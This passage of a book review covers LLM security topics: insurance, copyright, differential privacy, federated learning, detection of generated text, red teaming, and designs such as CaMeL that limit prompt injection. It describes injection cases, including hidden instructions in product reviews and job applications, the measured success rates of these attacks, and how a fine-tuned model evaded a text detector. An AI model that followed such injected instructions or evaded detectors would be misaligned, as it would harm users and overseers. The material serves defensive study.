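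Celeny and Maréchal therefore propose to infer the risk from companies' annual reports and share prices. In earlier work on cyber-risk, they used a program to convert each paragraph of a report into numbers representing its meaning and score it by its similarity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They sorted American listed companies into five groups by score and compared their share returns from 2009 to 2022. Shares in the highest-scoring group returned 0.56 percentage points a month more than those in the lowest-scoring group, which they interpret as investors' reward for bearing cyber-risk.

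"Large Language Models in Cybersecurity" estimates what a company would pay for insurance by multiplying the company's market value by the part of its return due to cyber-risk. If that part were 0.5% a year for a company worth $10 billion, the result would be $50 million a year. For language models, the book proposes replacing ATT&CK with a catalogue of risks specific to these models.

This is a rather weak basis for a premium. The difference of 0.56 points is statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest the chapter uses. A company may also write a lot about cyber-risk because its lawyers are cautious. And shareholders can be willing to pay much more to be rid of a risk than an insurer should expect to lose from it.

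The chapter's warning about simultaneous losses is more convincing. Many companies use the same few models, so one failure could lead them all to file claims at once and bankrupt an insurer. Celeny and Maréchal suggest that insurers require customers to disclose which models they depend on. A regulator could make this disclosure mandatory and so learn which models the economy relies on most.

Many American insurers have moved to exclude AI risks. General liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage, often did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they would pay. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, made three exclusions available. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

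Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed by April to use these exclusions or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by midyear. The number of customers who have lost cover is less clear, because a filing record is not the same as a policy.

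These exclusions do not directly refute chapter 15, which is about cyber insurance. In cyber policies, the problem is more often that AI is not mentioned. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this omission could lead to disputes over cyber and professional liability claims. Some insurers offer explicit cover. The Actuary Magazine's *Insights* mentions additions to AXA XL's policies for contaminated data and regulatory penalties, and a trial of generative AI liability insurance by the Chinese insurer PICC.

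Insurance can only encourage better security if insurers cover the risk and know which precautions reduce it. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You* argues that insurers have repeatedly mispriced cyber insurance because they generally have little idea what causes serious incidents. Its prediction that no customer will ever receive a payout for AI losses seems exaggerated, but the history of mispricing is a good reason to doubt that premiums will soon reward the right precautions.

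### Copyright

In chapter 16, Daniel M. German of the University of Victoria treats copyright as a security risk that affects availability. If a court orders a provider to withdraw a model, the provider's customers lose the service, as they would if an attack took it offline.

German asks whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted works, and whether the model or its output is legally a derivative work. The answers differ by country. American courts decide whether a use is fair by looking at its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. British and Canadian law permits copying for listed purposes such as research and news reporting. Japan has allowed the use of copyrighted works for "information analysis" since 2018, with few limits.

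Users of a model also face legal risks. Someone whose work was in the training data may claim rights in its output, and the user may not own that output. The US Copyright Office registered a graphic novel but refused to protect its individual images because the image generator Midjourney had made them. British law, by contrast, treats whoever arranged for a computer to create a work as its author. Microsoft has promised to cover copyright claims against paying customers of its Copilot assistants, which moves some of the legal risk from users to the provider.

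German advises developers to record where their training data came from and to let owners have the influence of their works removed from a model. Lawmakers could require the records fairly easily, but removal is much harder because training spreads each work's influence across a model's parameters.

Later rulings support the book's emphasis on where data came from. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a federal judge in California held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The damage was financial, since its models stayed on the market.

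Courts in different countries have also disagreed, as German expected. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' argument that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, ruling that the model did not store Getty's pictures. A week later a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Memorisation, which chapter 7 treats as a danger to privacy, can therefore also make a provider liable for copyright infringement.

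### Monitoring research

Chapter 17, by Maxime Würsch, Dimitri Percia David and Alain Mermoud, is about noticing new developments early. Counts of searches and citations lag behind research, and they become misleading when a word changes its meaning. The team instead used software to extract compound nouns from computer science papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from April to October 2023. Experts at the Cyber-Defence Campus chose 14 terms, such as "fine-tuning" and "alignment", and for each one the team listed the five nouns that appeared closest to it and most often.

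The results were poor. Four terms returned nothing, including "long attention", a very active field. The software did not connect abbreviations with full terms, so it missed much of the research on "LLMs". "Security" mostly returned papers on education, and "alignment" returned unrelated work on matching databases and genetic sequences.

Experts who contributed to the book judged the results and counted two as real discoveries. The nouns next to "conversational agent" pointed to systems of several agents that make online choices in unfamiliar areas, and the strength of this signal surprised the experts. The software also found "Ratatouille" next to "fine-tuning". The chapter describes Ratatouille as a dataset for work on unfamiliar kinds of data, but the paper it cites is about a program that invents recipes. The intended source was probably *Model Ratatouille*, by Ramé and colleagues, which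 presents a fine-tuning method for such data, so the software may well have found something useful that the chapter misidentified.

The chapter is meant to improve forecasting but contains no dated, checkable prediction. A better test would be to run the software on papers from 2017 and 2018 and see whether it picks out the Transformer earlier than citation counts would. If it passed, regulators could use it to decide which developments to examine first. Experts using the 2023 version would still have had to separate the useful results from the noise.

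## Mitigation: the defences the book proposes

Parts IV and V of the book cover defences that, unlike insurance and forecasting, might make a language model safer to use. A few offer a mathematical guarantee, while most only make failures rarer or encourage better habits. A guarantee matters because an attacker can keep trying until a rare failure occurs.

### Differential privacy

In chapter 19, Beat Buesser begins with two ways to reduce memorisation: removing personal details and removing duplicates from the training data. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence repeated about 60,000 times in C4, a popular collection of web text. Neither step is guaranteed to work, because filters miss things and researchers have identified people in supposedly anonymous data.

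Differential privacy does give a guarantee. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in only one record, such as one email. A training procedure M, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε limits how much the extra email can change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1, including the email makes no result more than about 1.11 times as likely, apart from δ. If ε is 3, the limit is about 20 times, a much weaker guarantee. The limit applies to each record rather than each person, so for someone who wrote 100 of the emails, an ε of 0.1 per email only guarantees a limit of e^10, or about 22,000 times.

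To get this guarantee, developers calculate how each training example would change the model, cap that change and add random noise to the total. This takes a lot of memory, and Buesser reports that training a whole language model this way currently greatly reduces its quality.

A more promising approach is to train normally on public text and add noise only during fine-tuning on private data. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-2 at an ε of 3. Their models scored better than earlier private models and even some trained without privacy protection. Yu and colleagues saved memory by fine-tuning only a small number of added parameters. Buesser still advises great caution with these methods.

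Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. If the model memorised a phone number from a public web page during its original training, it can still leak that number. PromptPATE likewise protects only the private examples placed in a model's prompts, so Buesser's conclusion is too broad when it suggests that the method protects models already trained on private data.

In chapter 26, Bryce and colleagues make a similar mistake about homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them. They write that a model trained on encrypted data cannot leak, but the paper they cite is about running a network, not training one. Whoever decrypts the model's output would also still see any memorised passage it contains.

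### Training one model across many organisations

Federated learning lets several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains the model on its own data and sends only the model updates to a server, which averages them. In chapter 21, Rachid Guerraoui and Nirupam Gupta of EPFL explain that a dishonest participant can send false updates, and that updates can reveal something about the training data.

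Suppose four honest hospitals propose to raise one parameter by 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average and the median are both 3.5. A dishonest fifth participant then sends 1,000. The average rises to 202.8, while the median only moves to 4. A larger false value would raise the average further but leave the median at 4.

The median protects less well when honest participants disagree. If they propose 2, 3, 40 and 50, the same lie moves the median from 21.5 to 40. More generally, Guerraoui and Gupta write that some error is unavoidable, and that it grows with the share of dishonest participants and with the differences between the honest ones. Such methods also work only if most participants are honest.

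To stop the changes from revealing private data, each participant can add noise to them. Guerraoui and Gupta give a formula for the amount. For long training runs it comes down to

σ ≥ 2kC × √(T × log(1/δ)) / (m × ε)

where σ is the amount of noise, k a constant, C the cap on each example's influence, T the number of training rounds and m the number of examples each participant holds. Halving ε therefore doubles the noise, and so does running four times as many rounds. Participants with twice as much data need only half the noise.

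The two protections conflict because noise makes honest contributions differ more, so a false one is harder to recognise. With the usual methods, the combined error grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is a serious problem for a model with billions of them. Guerraoui and Gupta know of one method that avoids this, but its computing time rises exponentially with the number of dishonest participants. They regard an efficient solution as an open problem.

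### What researchers can prove about manipulated inputs

Chapter 20, by Guerraoui and Rafael Pinot of Sorbonne University, is about inputs altered to fool a model. In its main example, a classifier labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after changes too small for people to see. Guerraoui and Pinot say that undefended models misclassify about 99% of such pictures.

Researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label of a particular picture. One method adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes the label the classifier gives most often. If the majority is large enough, no small change can overturn it. The best guarantees of this kind reached barely 70% on a standard test, which Guerraoui and Pinot consider too low for real applications. Developers can also train a model on manipulated pictures, which sometimes works reasonably well but comes with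 no guarantee. Researchers have broken most other published defences.

Nobody has proved whether a model can be both highly accurate and robust. Several theorems suggest that robustness is very hard to achieve, but they may assume an unrealistically strong attacker.

These guarantees are hard to apply to chatbots because they depend on a sensible measure of how much an input has changed. For pictures, one can add up the differences between pixels. But adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it.

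### Detecting generated text

In chapter 22, Henrique Da Silva Gameiro of EPFL examines software that tries to recognise text written by language models. OpenAI's detector recognised only 26% of such text, and OpenAI reported that it also wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew the detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Suppose a chatbot wrote 100 out of 1,000 student essays. A detector with OpenAI's rates would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the 900 that students wrote themselves, so about three in four accused students would be innocent. A detector that classified both kinds of essay correctly 99% of the time would catch 99 and wrongly flag nine. But if a chatbot wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, even this detector would accuse about as many innocent students as guilty ones. The chapter also mentions preliminary evidence that false accusations are far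 more common for neurodivergent people and non-native English speakers.

Detectors built for one narrow task did much better. Veselovsky and colleagues reached about 99% accuracy, but such results depend on the writer using a model and prompts similar to those in the detector's training data. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui tested what happens when this condition is not met in *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They fine-tuned a model using the detector's verdicts and the human texts the detector had been trained on. The model escaped detection, and retraining the detector on the model's labelled output did not help.

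A watermark is more reliable if the model's operator cooperates. In one scheme, the software marks a random part of the vocabulary as "green" before each token and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from it. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text without the watermark should contain about 100 green tokens. The chance of it containing 140 or more is roughly one in 100 million, so a false accusation is very unlikely.

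However, paraphrasing the text with another model can remove the watermark. It also defeats DetectGPT, which compares the probability of a text with that of slightly reworded versions. DetectGPT's score fell from 96.5 to 59.8, where 50 is no better than guessing. Providers could instead store everything their models write and search it for similar passages, but repeated paraphrasing defeats this as well. Such an archive would also be a privacy risk, which the chapter doesn't discuss. Neither watermarks nor archives help when someone runs an open model on their own computer.

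Da Silva Gameiro therefore advises against relying on detectors for anything important. This is the right conclusion, particularly where someone could lose a degree or a job over a false accusation.

### Red teaming

Red teaming lets developers find a model's failures before attackers do. In chapter 24, Ruiu describes a shift from writing test prompts by hand to using programs that generate them in large numbers. Automated testing needs a second program to check whether an output is harmful, and this program also makes mistakes. Ruiu suggests that organisations share test data so that smaller developers can afford proper testing.

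A red team can show that a model fails but not that it is safe. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000, or 1,000 failures a day on a service with a million daily conversations. Attackers may cause failures more often than that, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

Later results support this caution. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 prompt injection tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and none of the injections succeeded. They warn against concluding that the model is immune, because a large public competition produced successful attacks against every frontier model it evaluated.

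### User training, local models and standards

Sebastiano Panichella argues in chapter 18 that users need to learn about privacy, bias and attacks. Most of his practical advice is for programmers, who should review generated code as carefully as their colleagues' code and run tools that search it for known flaws. This is sensible, but the chapter gives no evidence of how much such training reduces mistakes. Training also cannot help users who have no way to notice an attack, such as instructions hidden in a document.

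In chapter 23, Zachary Schillaci explains how an organisation can run a model on its own computers, so that its prompts never reach an outside provider. A model with 13 billion parameters needs 26 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and serving 32 requests of 512 tokens each takes another 16 gigabytes. Schillaci recommends a graphics card with 40 gigabytes, which costs about 10,000 francs, but this is 2 gigabytes less than the total required. Storing each parameter in half a byte would shrink the model to 6.5 gigabytes, so everything would fit, but it could reduce the model's quality.

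Running a model locally protects the prompts, but the model can still follow injected instructions or leak memorised text. The organisation also loses the provider's safety filters and must build its own if it wants them. Criminals can run the same open models without filters, as Schillaci acknowledges.

Local models also reduce Switzerland's dependence on foreign services, a dependence that worried the Cyber-Defence Campus. In 2023, using a local model mostly meant running a foreign one, such as Meta's Llama-2, on Swiss computers. In September 2025, EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open model developed in Switzerland.

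Chapter 25, by Subhabrata Majumdar, covers standards. The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, under which organisations assign responsibility for AI risks and identify, measure and manage them. NIST says the accompanying playbook is not a checklist. OWASP, a foundation for software security, lists the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues methods of attacking AI systems, much as its ATT&CK does for ordinary computer systems.

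Standards have developed since then. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI and allows it to seek certification. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. OWASP updated its list for 2025 and kept prompt injection in first place. SC Media describes OWASP's 2025 guidance as a practical set of defences. These documents help organisations remember known risks, but a company can comply with all of them and still have an assistant that follows injected instructions.

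### Limiting what an injected model can do

Chapter 27, by Majumdar and Terry Vogelsang, offers the book's most useful advice on prompt injection. Its approach builds on a proposal by Nathan Hamiel, a colleague of Vogelsang's at Kudelski Security. In *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design* (2023), Hamiel argued that developers should limit the damage from these attacks, since nobody could fully prevent them.

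Majumdar and Vogelsang recommend four steps. Take an online shop with an assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds:

1. **Decide what needs protection, and from whom.** The shop wants to protect its money and its customers' addresses. An attacker could be a customer, or someone who hides instructions in a product review that the model reads.
2. **Do not use a model where a failure would be unacceptable.** An ordinary login page checks customers' identity, and staff approve large refunds.
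3. **Give the model as little access as possible.** The shop's software looks up orders using the customer number from the login, so the model cannot request anyone else's.
4. **Check inputs and outputs with fixed rules.** Before paying a refund, a program checks that the order belongs to the customer, that the warehouse has received the item and that the money will go back to the original card.

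An attacker who takes over this assistant can only obtain refunds that the shop's rules would allow anyway. The assistant could still give customers false information or send them to a fraudulent website, so the shop should also remove links to other sites from the assistant's answers.

These limits hold because ordinary software enforces them. Majumdar and Vogelsang call input filters the first line of defence, but these filters have the same weakness as LLM firewalls. Where security matters more than speed, they suggest using a second language model as a filter, but an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

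Companies still use this approach. The talk *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* (2026) describes how the payment company Stripe controls where its agents can send data and asks people to confirm some actions.

### CaMeL and later designs

The shop's assistant is easy to restrict because it has few tasks. An office assistant that reads documents and sends messages needs broad permissions to be useful, and an attacker could do serious damage with them.

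CaMeL, a design presented in 2025 by Edoardo Debenedetti (one of the book's reviewers) and colleagues, addresses this problem. It develops an idea that the programmer Simon Willison published in April 2023, in which one model plans the work and another reads untrusted text. Chapter 27 does not mention Willison's idea.

Suppose a manager asks the assistant to send Julie a summary of all job applications. The planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the applications, passes them to a second model to summarise, and sends the summary to Julie. The second model has no tools. If an application contains an instruction to email everything to a stranger, that instruction may mislead the second model, but the program has no step for sending that email. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and can block an action that would send private data to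 the wrong person.

This guarantee covers the assistant's actions but not the accuracy of what it writes, so an applicant could still trick the second model into writing a flattering summary.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The success rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%.

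The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately. No attack in their tests succeeded after that.

The main drawback is that the assistant completes fewer tasks. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Sending instructions and data separately lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing the data, so it could not adjust to anything unexpected.

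The software may also fall short of the design. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's tracking can miss some indirect effects of untrusted data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python, the language the planning model writes in, make strong guarantees difficult, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

CaMeL is one of six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025). Buesser co-wrote the paper, as did Debenedetti and Ana-Maria Cretu, two of the book's reviewers. Willison highlights the paper's argument that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models.

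Majumdar and Vogelsang were therefore right to recommend narrow tasks and few permissions. Their four steps are probably enough for an assistant like the shop's, but they are not enough for an office assistant, because chapter 27 lets the model that reads untrusted text also choose what to do next. CaMeL separates these two jobs, and a company that wants a more capable assistant should probably accept its lower success rate.

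### Language models as a defence

In chapter 26, Bryce and colleagues argue that language models can also help defenders. Models can find flaws in code, extract useful details from security warnings, and explain unusual network activity. DarkBERT, a model trained on text from the dark web, can help analysts study criminals' methods. Google has fine-tuned a model to detect and explain malicious software.

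Most of these examples show that a model can do a task, not that it does it better than existing tools. In one, GPT-4 writes code for the encryption standard ASCON. Encryption code can produce correct results and still leak secrets, for example through the time it takes to run, so working code is weak evidence of security.

The case for defensive use is stronger now. AI helped to find the PHP flaws before any known attack, and evidence suggests it can also help repair flaws. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that combine language models with conventional security tools. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.
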